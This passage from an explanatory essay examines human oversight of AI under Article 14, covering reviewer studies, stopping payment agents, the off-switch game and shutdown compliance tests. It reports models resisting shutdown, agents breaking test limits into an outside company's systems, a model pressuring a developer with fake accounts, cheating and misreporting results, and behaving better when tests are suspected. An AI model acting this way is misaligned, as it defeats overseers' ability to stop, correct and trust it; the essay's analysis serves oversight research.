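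In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent's finished work. They gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a hidden defect, and sometimes visibly failed its checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. An overseer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the oversight works.

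*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software firm's records to examine what happens to review when agents multiply the amount of work. It followed 802 developers whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Within ten months, proposed code changes per active developer increased from about 21 to about 44 a month. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

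| Measure at the firm | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Code changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Code changes reviewed by an automated tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The data do not establish that the missing human reviews had been a waste of time. Human review may have caught few of the faults that lead to a reversal, but the automated reviewers may have caught them instead, or the AI's code may have had fewer faults to begin with. Reversals are also a crude measure. They miss defects that nobody has noticed, failures that developers fix with a new change, and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

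The study is better evidence about reviewers' capacity. The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. An auditor who counted only approvals would have concluded that human oversight had increased.

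*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the analysis by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a few very productive contributors accounted for it.

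### What makes overseers better

The evidence is strongest for giving overseers independent information. The hotline staff could check a score against the original records, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had nothing to check a recommendation against. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did well when a failed check showed them that something was wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that when people and AI judge a case independently and a formula combines their answers, the result is reliably better than either alone. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' proposal that reviewers write down their own view first, though doing so takes longer and works only if they actually form one.

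The evidence on time is mostly indirect. Reviews with comments became rarer as the load rose at the firm in He and colleagues' study, and Anthropic's testers did worse after many requests, but neither study randomly gave some reviewers more time and compared the results. One way to give reviewers more time per case is to have them review fewer cases. Suppose the welfare software can mark 100 of its 1,000 refusals as doubtful, and those 100 include 15 of the 20 wrong ones. If the caseworker from the first example reviewed only those 100, they would correct 9 errors and add about 3. The total would fall from 20 to about 14, whereas reviewing all 1,000 raised it to 37. The five errors among the unmarked refusals would go uncaught, and the method fails if the software assigns high confidence to its errors.

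The evidence that training helps is weaker than its popularity suggests. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The warning about discrimination in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not help either. Training may need to include feedback on which decisions turned out to be wrong, which the professionals in that experiment said they lacked. Explanations of individual outputs made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this may reflect other features of the experiments that used explanations.

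Seeded errors, like those in AESIA's "forced error" tests, measure oversight, and Anthropic's 13.6 percent comes from such a test. They may also improve it. If people miss failures because failures are rare, planting some should keep them more alert. It also gives them something to find, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that overseers of highly accurate systems can come to feel useless. Airports insert images of weapons into luggage X-rays for much the same reason. But none of the studies described here compared reviewers with and without planted errors, so the benefit for AI oversight remains a reasonable guess.

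Overseers need the authority to refuse a recommendation, but that authority is far from enough. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment could reject any recommendation, yet in later interviews they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Authority also gives people more opportunity to overturn correct outputs. The hotline required a supervisor to approve each override, which may have been a fair compromise because staff still departed from wrong scores and the rule could have discouraged careless overrides. The researchers did not test the hotline without that rule.

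### Testing one deployment

Because overseers' ability to catch errors varies so much, Walter (2023) argues that organisations should use human overseers only where they have proved effective in that specific case. The welfare office would therefore have to measure the three quantities in the formula under ordinary working conditions.

The office could log the software's output and the caseworker's final decision on every claim, then have experts who see neither decide a random sample of 1,000 claims. If the experts are right, the office could use their decisions to estimate the software's error rate and the caseworkers' false-override rate, each to within about one percentage point. It would learn how the software would have done alone while caseworkers still made every real decision.

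The same sample would give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, because it would contain only about 20 errors. If caseworkers caught 60 percent of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. With 100 planted errors, the margin shrinks to about 10 points either way. The office should spread them thinly, perhaps one in every 100 claims, even though the test would then take 10,000 claims. If one claim in ten contained a planted error, caseworkers would see errors far more often than usual and would probably look harder, so the test would overstate their normal catch rate. Some of the planted errors should come late in the day, when Anthropic's figures suggest that people will do worst.

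Before seeing the results, the office should decide how many wrongful payments it would accept to prevent one wrongful refusal. Otherwise it can choose the ratio that favours whatever it already does. It should also test a separate group of caseworkers without the software for comparison, and repeat the whole test after any major software update.

If review causes more harm than it prevents, an office covered by Article 14 cannot simply dismiss its reviewers. It can give them only the doubtful claims, provide better records to check against, or require a second opinion before an override, and then measure the effect again.

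In a monitoring job like the one in Tempe, ordinary work would produce too few failures to measure how often the operator catches them. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. A company would have to stage the failures, for example by sending a dummy pedestrian across a closed track when the operator has been in the car for three hours and does not expect it.

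## Can the ability to stop a system be guaranteed?

The operator in Tempe looked up about a second before the crash and had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, but could not prevent it. Noticing an error does little good unless someone can also stop the system in time, and an attempt to stop it can fail at several points.

### What a successful stop requires

Suppose the welfare office has an AI agent that pays approved claims, and it starts paying the wrong people. Someone has to notice the mistake, decide that it justifies a halt, and have the authority to order one. The command has to reach the agent, the agent has to halt, and it has to halt in a safe state, in which it does no further harm.

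Every step has to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose staff notice the fault in 90 percent of cases, and someone with authority decides to halt the agent in 95 percent of those cases. The command arrives 99 percent of the time, the agent halts 98 percent of the time, and the halted state is safe 95 percent of the time. All five steps then succeed in about 79 percent of cases. An agent that always halted on command would raise this only to about 80 percent, while staff who noticed every fault would raise it to about 88 percent. The stop button that Article 14(4)(e) requires therefore depends heavily on the people who must notice the fault and decide to halt the agent.

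A stop command can fail to reach every part of an agent, because an agent is often more than one program on one machine. It may have started helper agents elsewhere, which keep working if only the original receives the command.

The office can also stop an agent in two different ways. It can send the agent an instruction to stop, which works only if the agent complies, or it can cut the agent off by switching off the machine or cancelling the password the agent uses to make payments. Cancelling the password stops the payments even if the agent keeps running, because the bank rejects its orders. Much of the disagreement about guarantees concerns instructions, and would matter less if operators could always rely on cutting the agent off.

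### Faster than a person can react

A person may need 30 seconds to read a warning, understand it and press a stop button. An agent that takes ten actions a second completes 300 in that time. If each action is a wrong payment of €400, the organisation has lost €120,000 before the agent stops. Training staff to react twice as fast would still leave 150 wrong payments.

The damage depends on the agent's speed as well as the person's, so the office could slow the agent down. At one payment every ten seconds, only three would go out while the person reacted. But a run of 10,000 payments, which takes the fast agent about 17 minutes, would take almost 28 hours. *Regulating AI Agents* makes the general point that effective oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the reason for using an agent.

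An automatic kill switch can stop a system faster than a person can, but it needs a trigger. *Regulating AI Agents* objects that someone has to foresee and specify the triggering event, which is often impossible when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. A trigger that is too sensitive also causes problems. Uber had its test car wait one second before emergency braking because the software raised false alarms.

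### When halting does harm

If a stop command cut the power to a car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour, the car would coast to a halt in a lane of fast traffic. A safe stop means slowing down, steering to the side of the road and switching on the hazard lights, so part of the car has to keep working after the command arrives. If the fault is in the steering software, the car needs another way to steer.

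Stopping a payment run partway is less dramatic but causes the same problem. If someone halts a run of 10,000 payments after 6,200, the other 3,800 claimants go unpaid. If staff then restart the run from the beginning, the first 6,200 receive two payments. The halt may also come after the software debits the office's account but before it credits the claimant, so the two sets of records disagree.

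Database engineers usually solve the last of these by treating the two entries as one transaction, which either finishes or leaves no trace. With a reliable log as well, the stop button can let the agent finish the current payment and prevent it from starting others, and staff can resume at payment 6,201. The agent may make one more wrong payment, but that is worth accepting to keep the records consistent.

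The remedy works because one organisation controls the whole run. But an agent that has emailed a claimant's employer, suspended a payment and booked an interview has acted in three places, and no single command can reverse all three actions. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that a rollback, the engineering term for a return to an earlier condition, needs a clearly defined safe state, and that there may be none when an agent takes irreversible actions. In this example, the employer has already read the email, and stopping the agent can't undo that. The designer of such an agent therefore has to decide what would count as a safe halt for each task, and exclude any task that doesn't have one.

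### The off-switch game

An agent might fail to halt for mechanical reasons, but a more worrying possibility is that it would act to prevent the halt. A robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once somebody has switched it off, so a robot that chooses whatever best achieves its goal may have a reason to disable the switch, even if it does not fear death.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when such a robot would leave the switch alone. The robot is considering one action. It can act immediately, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is.

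Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person judges perfectly, the person allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving the decision to the person, and it has a reason to preserve the switch because the person's choice gives it information it lacks.

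People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead only with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one goes ahead with probability *e*. The value of waiting becomes

6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*

which falls to zero at *e* = 6/14, or about 0.43. Beyond that point the robot does better to switch itself off than to consult someone so unreliable.

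That outcome is harmless, if unhelpful. A more confident robot is harder to control, as the same calculation shows for other probabilities.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is best while *e* is below | Beyond that, the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% | switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% | bypasses the person |
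| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% | bypasses the person |

When the robot is 99 percent confident, it no longer benefits from consulting a person who errs one time in thirty. At 100 percent, it gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect judge, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting. Bypassing the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not have an off switch. But the robot's confidence may be misplaced, in which case it could bypass a person who was right.

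Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want would be easy to correct but of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot's uncertainty should match what it actually does not know. They found that extra uncertainty reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

### Where the assumptions fail

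The result depends on the person knowing at least as much as the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) relaxes that assumption with an example about deleting files. The person knows whether a computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI doesn't, but it knows which version the code for the job suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code for 1.0 is worth +3 on 1.0 and −1 on 2.0, where it only fails. Running code for 2.0 is worth +5 on 2.0 and −5 on 1.0, where it crashes the computer.

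If the AI always asks, the person does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. The best policy therefore has the AI bypass the person half the time, even though both want the same thing and the person is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information, or the AI less, made the AI defer less often, so better dashboards may not make a system easier to stop.

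The problem in the example goes away if either side can tell the other everything it knows, because the other can then safely make every decision. But an agent that has read 10,000 files can realistically pass on only a summary, and Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can also reduce deference.

Several other assumptions are doubtful for real overseers. The original game has a single round, the robot loses nothing by asking, and it can learn what people want only from the person. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide. The model also assumes that people make occasional mistakes, and fewer when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and calls the original assumptions about both typically unrealistic.

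The evidence on overseers suggests that the pattern of their errors matters. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers let through about 86 percent of the dangerous ones. If the person in the first example did the same and never blocked a good action, waiting would be worth 6 − 8 × 0.86, or about −0.9, which is worse than switching off. Real users might do better, but much of the evidence is about people who judge poorly, while the theory gives a machine a reason to defer to people who judge well.

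The hardest assumption to transfer from the game is that the machine has an explicit estimate of what the person wants, treats that estimate as uncertain, and revises it in response to what the person does. Nobody writes such an estimate into a language model, and a trained model may or may not behave as though it had one. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI agent might not value learning what people want, and that even one that does might not learn it correctly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that an agent gains by preserving people's power to correct it if it is uncertain of its objective and correctly treats people as the source of that objective, but not if it treats its goal as settled and sees intervention only as interference.

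### Building in a willingness to stop

One response is to build the willingness to stop into the agent. Ordinary training combines helpfulness, honesty and obedience into a single score, so a large enough gain in one can outweigh a loss in another. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five separate scores, weighted so that deference to people counts most and the ordinary task counts least. For example, if bypassing a person loses the agent 200 points and the task can never earn it more than 10, no success at the task can make up for that loss.

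Nayebi proves that an agent which maximises this combination exactly will wait for the person in a one-round game and keep the switch working. For an agent that has learned the scores only approximately, the proof puts an upper limit on the chance of a violation, and this limit rises with the size of the learning errors. This is real progress because it identifies how small the errors must be to keep that limit low, but someone still has to show that a trained model's errors are small enough in situations nobody has tested. Nayebi also shows that an agent can always permit shutdown and still do more harm than good, because shutdown prevents harm only if the person uses the switch when it is needed.

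An earlier approach modifies the learning process so that frequent interruptions don't distort what the agent learns. Without this change, a warehouse robot that staff often halt near the loading bay might learn to avoid the bay. *The Veto Variable* notes that the guarantees for this approach cover particular learning algorithms and describe the behavior those algorithms approach in the long run, so they do not extend to every agent a company might use.

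Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. How worrying this is depends partly on the reasons for expecting it to continue. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that this is far from showing that they would do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe. An agent may have several goals, including respect for human wishes, and a catastrophe would set back most goals. A request to stop also gives the agent evidence that continuing would be bad. Thorstad gives the example of a pet dog that would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked.

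Thorstad also criticises a mathematical argument that agents will probably avoid shutdown in situations unlike their training. The argument assumes that training does not constrain what an agent does in new situations, so every goal consistent with the training is equally likely. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. In the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*, some kinds of training carried over to very different situations and others did not, so the results support neither extreme.

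Remedies can also make agents less useful. Thorstad describes a method for training agents to be neutral about how long they run, which removes one motive for avoiding shutdown. In a simple computer game, such an agent collects as many coins as it can in the time it has, but chooses at random between a short game and a long one. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one offers 2, it averages 1.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would collect 2. If the long game offers 100, it averages about 50 instead of 100. The method's developers acknowledge this loss.

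These are good reasons to doubt that disaster follows from the theory alone, but they are less help to providers, who must ensure under Article 14 that staff can interrupt a hiring tool or a payment agent in routine use. An agent that would stop before causing a catastrophe, but finishes a payment run after being told to stop, does not meet that requirement.

### What undecidability does and does not rule out

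Some writers argue that a guarantee is mathematically impossible. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) bases this claim on the halting problem, the question of whether a computer program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this question for every program and input.

No checker can read any program and always report correctly whether it would ever do something forbidden. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would do the forbidden thing if the checker reported "safe" and avoid it if the checker reported "unsafe", so the checker would be wrong either way. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of this argument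 with an AI model as the program. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

No single procedure can verify every possible program, but people can still verify some individual programs. A program that adds two numbers and stops is easy to check, and an engineer can check a lift controller with 50 possible states by going through all 50. Melo and colleagues make the same point about AI, and recommend building systems from parts with proven properties instead of checking arbitrary systems afterwards.

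A typical neural network is on the favourable side of this line. It performs a fixed number of calculations for each output, so every run ends. If its input has a fixed length of *L* bits, an engineer could in principle test all 2^*L* inputs. For large models, the size of this task makes it impractical long before undecidability becomes a problem. Even an input of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, has roughly 10³⁰ possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take some 40 trillion years.

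Stopping is harder to guarantee for agents because they run in a loop. The software acts on the model's output, feeds the result back, and repeats this until the model signals that it has finished, which it may never do. Melo and colleagues restore the guarantee with a counter that ends the loop after a set number of rounds, whatever the model outputs. This guarantees a stop, but a crude one. A counter set to 1,000 rounds will end a payment run at round 1,000 even if that leaves claimants unpaid, and it won't prevent an agent from causing harm in round 3.

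Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, answers Melo and colleagues with a stronger claim. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though checking it may take impossibly long, but argues that if a system can keep rewriting itself, no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property that holds today will survive the next change. On this view, a second AI supervisor does not help, since one capable of auditing a fully general system would be just as hard to verify.

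This result also concerns all possible systems, so a developer could still permit only changes that leave the stop mechanism untouched, and prove that those changes are safe. Such a system gives up some generality, as Gumbau Mezquita would point out, but a welfare office does not need software that can modify itself without limit. Nayebi reaches a similar compromise. It is undecidable whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever resist correction, but an auditor can efficiently check whether it does so within a limited number of steps.

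These theorems do not rule out stopping a system by cutting its power. It may be impossible to predict what a program will do, but no program can run on a machine without power. To stop an agent this way, the operator must control every machine it runs on. Whether that is possible depends less on computability than on who has access to the machines and whether the agent has been copied elsewhere.

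### Limits set beforehand

*Regulating AI Agents* objects that Article 14(4) naively assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. The main reply is that if people are too slow to stop an agent in the middle of a task, they can restrict what it is able to do before it starts. The voluntary code for general-purpose models lists loss of control as a risk, but does not discuss specific measures such as emergency stops at the level of the model.

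*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* agrees that watching each action defeats the purpose of having an agent. It proposes that people instead set limits in advance by specifying what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it in unclear cases, and when it must hand a decision back. People then revise the limits based on what the agent did.

Suppose the welfare office has a second agent that makes emergency payments, usually about 30 an hour at €400 each. The office can restrict the agent's permissions so that it can pay claimants but cannot change anyone's bank details. The office can also cap the agent's spending at €20,000 in any hour, which leaves room for a busy day, and have the bank hold each payment for two hours so that the office can still reverse it.

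If the agent now goes wrong and pays out ten times a second, it reaches the cap after 50 payments, in five seconds. The loss is at most €20,000, instead of the €120,000 that would have gone out while someone reached for the button, and staff can recover all of it if they act within two hours. Unlike the trigger of a kill switch, the cap limits the damage even if nobody foresaw what would go wrong.

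An hourly cap still allows €960,000 to go out over a weekend if nobody is watching. The office should therefore add a rule that the agent stops when it reaches the cap and waits for the human overseer, who would then have hours to think instead of seconds.

Limits of this kind have to be enforced outside the agent, for example in the bank's software, because an agent that can edit its own spending limit is not bound by it. They also have to be secure enough that the agent cannot get around them. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents went beyond the limits set for a test and broke into an outside company's systems, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. Onwurah asked the government whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient.

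Some harms cannot be prevented by capping a quantity. Leaking even one medical file is irreversible, so the only useful limit is to give the agent no access to it. Other harms consist entirely of permitted actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes an agent that manages a research leader's calendar and declines meetings one at a time, each for a sensible reason. Over a week, most of the meetings it declines are with students, whom the leader has a duty to supervise. No limit on single actions would have caught this. Someone has to read the record, and that person has all the weaknesses of human reviewers.

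The paper also acknowledges that documented limits and regular inspections can become a ritual that only looks like control. It suggests that agents now in use do not meet its technical conditions, and concludes that organisations should put off high-risk uses until agents can meet them. So although the paper argues that overseeing agents under Article 14 is possible, its practical advice for many present uses is close to the precautionary view.

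### What would settle the matter

A demonstration would be enough to show that an operator can cut a system off. The operator would list every machine, helper agent and password the system uses, cut them all off, and have an outside team look for anything still running. The vetoed California bill would have required developers to be able to do something similar with the copies they controlled. The operator would have to repeat the demonstration whenever the system gains access to something new, and it would not show whether copies held by other people can be stopped.

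Whether a model complies with an instruction to stop is a matter of probability, and researchers have begun to measure how often models fail to do so. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested seven models by giving them authorised requests to stop in the middle of tasks, and a way to verify those requests. Across the models, the non-compliance rate was 0.8 percent in one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent in another, and 1.4 percent in sessions recorded from real developers. The rate for Qwen 3.8 27B was 0.9 percent in the first set but 11.7 percent in the second, so a low rate in one setting is weak evidence of a low rate in another.

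Four of the models complied in all 3,000 of their trials on the recorded sessions. If the trials were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put each model's failure rate below 0.1 percent. But the trials reused the same 50 sessions, and if each session counted only once, the limit would be 6 percent. Adding more varied sessions would narrow that range faster than running more trials of the same ones. The tests would also have to include cases in which stopping conflicts with something important, since Thorstad objects that nothing harmful was at stake in an earlier leading study.

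Models can also obey stop requests that they should ignore. In a smaller test that gave the models no way to check who had sent a request, Biyani and colleagues planted unauthorised stop requests in the data the models were reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 requests, while Qwen stopped for none. An outsider who can halt a benefits system at will is also a danger to claimants, so a useful test has to count both failures to stop when properly asked and stops triggered by unauthorised requests.

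The off-switch game predicts that a model will defer less to its overseer as it becomes more confident in its plan. Researchers could test this on trained models by varying that confidence and how reliable the overseer has been. If deference falls as confidence rises, as in the table above, models may become harder to stop as they become more accurate. If deference stays high regardless of confidence, the models are behaving more as they would under Nayebi's ranking, and the theory gives less cause for concern.

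For the welfare office, the useful evidence would come from drills with its own staff. Someone would introduce a fault without warning, and the office would record who noticed, how long each step took, what the agent did in the meantime, and whether claimants received the right money afterwards. The office would need about 300 drills without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the whole stopping process fails less than 1 percent of the time. At one drill a week, that would take nearly six years, and the office will probably have replaced the agent by then. It would therefore have to run most of the drills on a test copy, with staff who know that no real money is at stake.

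## What can developers establish before release?

The welfare office can rehearse stopping its payment agent, but drills cover only the faults that somebody thought to introduce. The office did not train the model inside the agent, so for any other fault it depends on what the developer found out before releasing that model.

### What the institute and the developers admit

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026, from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute. They wrote that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. A model could act as intended nearly every time without anyone having a way to ensure that it always will. The directors added that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can ensure the safety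 of more capable systems.

De Zoete and Burnikell also forecast in the letter that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they say they are "highly uncertain" about this. They reason that AI increasingly does the research that produces new AI, which could leave less time to assess each model. According to Anthropic figures reported by Faisal, AI led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The directors were right to be uncertain, because researchers can also use AI to improve oversight, so six months of growth cannot settle how far oversight will fall behind.

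Developers make similar admissions. Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), found that the company would probably have to speed up its work on reducing risks to keep them low. OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performs better but may also be harder to monitor. Such statements are more credible than the companies' reassurances because companies gain little commercially from making them.

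### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no serious failure. By the 3/*n* rule, it can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model a million times a day, that limit allows up to 300 serious failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need about 3 million tests with no serious failure.

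The calculation would still work with one failure among the 10,000 tests, but the limit would rise to about 4.7 in 10,000, or 470 failures a day.

The rule also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If graders notice only a share *d* of the failures, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *d*), so if they miss half, it doubles to 600 a day. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes nearly missing such failures. The tests gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 programming tasks with a tempting way to cheat, and on almost all of them the model appeared never to cheat. An automated grader marked some answers as cheating, but the model's explanations were so plausible that peralice first suspected the grader was wrong. On closer reading, peralice found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

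The most important condition is that the tests resemble real use. A developer can meet it fairly well for hiring interviews or benefit claims, but nobody can draw a random sample of everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do. The model may also behave differently because it identifies its input as a likely test, a problem that older software did not pose.

### When the model suspects a test

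The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Such an evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. Considering this possibility is weaker than being convinced of it and does not by itself change what the model does, but it makes an evaluation that finds no misbehavior harder to interpret.

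A worst case shows how much harder it is to put a limit on failures in use when a model can recognize tests. Suppose the model treats a share *a* of tests and a share *b* of real uses as likely tests, never fails in those cases, and otherwise fails equally often in both settings. Its failure rate in use is then (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*) times its failure rate in tests. If *a* is 96 percent and *b* is zero, the model fails 25 times as often in use as in tests. It would have treated all but 400 of the 10,000 clean tests as likely tests, so the limit rises from 300 failures a day to 7,500.

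If the model also suspected a test in 96 percent of real uses, the multiplier would be 1 and the original limit would stand. The danger comes from the difference between the rates of suspicion in tests and in real use, so a high rate in tests is not enough to establish it. Readers therefore need developers to publish both rates.

There is some evidence that models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In one of the programming tasks, peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the result very tentative, since it came from a couple of days' work on one task, chosen because models cheat on it. Still, someone who had tested Fable 5.2 only with the extra line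 would have underestimated how often it cheated without the line by a factor of almost five.

The same difficulty has divided the experts who investigated the July 2026 incident in the institute's cybersecurity tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because they were better trained or because they were aware of being tested. The better scores alone fit either explanation. Improvement due to training should carry over to real use, at least in similar situations, while improvement due to awareness may disappear once the tests end.

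Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. Failing a test can therefore give a developer good reason to hold a model back, even when passing it would be weak grounds for release.

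### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, might reveal what a model's behaviour does not show. Researchers often record the activity inside the network while it processes text about a topic such as deception, then compare it with the activity for other text. If one pattern reliably accompanies deception, they can watch for it later. They can also strengthen or suppress the pattern to test whether it affects the model's output, which provides better evidence than a correlation.

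Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview. A user asked the model to rewrite some code, which meant deleting files, but forgot to supply the tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead, and as it did so, a pattern that researchers associate with guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active. The pattern is not evidence that the model feels guilt or shame, but it suggests that the model had not simply misunderstood its instructions. Nobody could have learned that from the empty files. The damage was small, and such behaviour appeared only in earlier versions of the model.

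Anthropic also used these methods to study test awareness in Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each test record, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 received such a score in 43 percent of the records, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 5. This measure is more useful than counting how often the model mentions a test, because a model can treat a situation as a test without writing that down.

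However, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. Awareness could make a choice better, worse or merely different. Researchers could estimate the effect by suppressing the relevant pattern and repeating the tests. If misbehaviour rose from, say, 3 to 12 percent, readers would know that the ordinary tests had understated it. If it stayed at 3 percent, the high rate of awareness would be less worrying. The comparison would need controls, because suppressing a pattern can also disturb other parts of the model's work.

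For now, interpretability is better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Investigators can follow up a pattern linked to deception, but if they find none, the model may still deceive in a way nobody has learned to recognise. The judge that scores the records is also a model and can be wrong. Anthropic's own specialists have no complete account of how a leading model works, so nobody can yet inspect one and certify that it has no dangerous tendency.

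### Arguing that a model is safe enough

No single test or tool is sufficient, so developers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that British nuclear operators must give their regulator. Its main claim must be limited to a specific harm and specific conditions, such as "This model is unlikely to sabotage our research while we use it with these monitors," so that critics can challenge each step of the argument. Nobody could check the claim "This model is safe," because it covers every use and every harm.

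Anthropic's risk reports have roughly this form. The February *Risk Report* (2026) organises its argument about sabotage as numbered claims, beginning with expectations based on experience with earlier models. The April report on Mythos Preview describes how the model might cause harm, then the method of assessment, then the evidence, which includes monitoring during training and tests of whether the model can keep secrets or reason without writing its reasoning down. Those abilities matter because a model that could not conceal a harmful plan would struggle to carry it out.

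This structure lets an outsider find the weakest step, as the evaluation group METR did in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. But the model already scored close to the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so the tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. The conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, who knew the work better than any outsider would but could easily all overlook the same problem.

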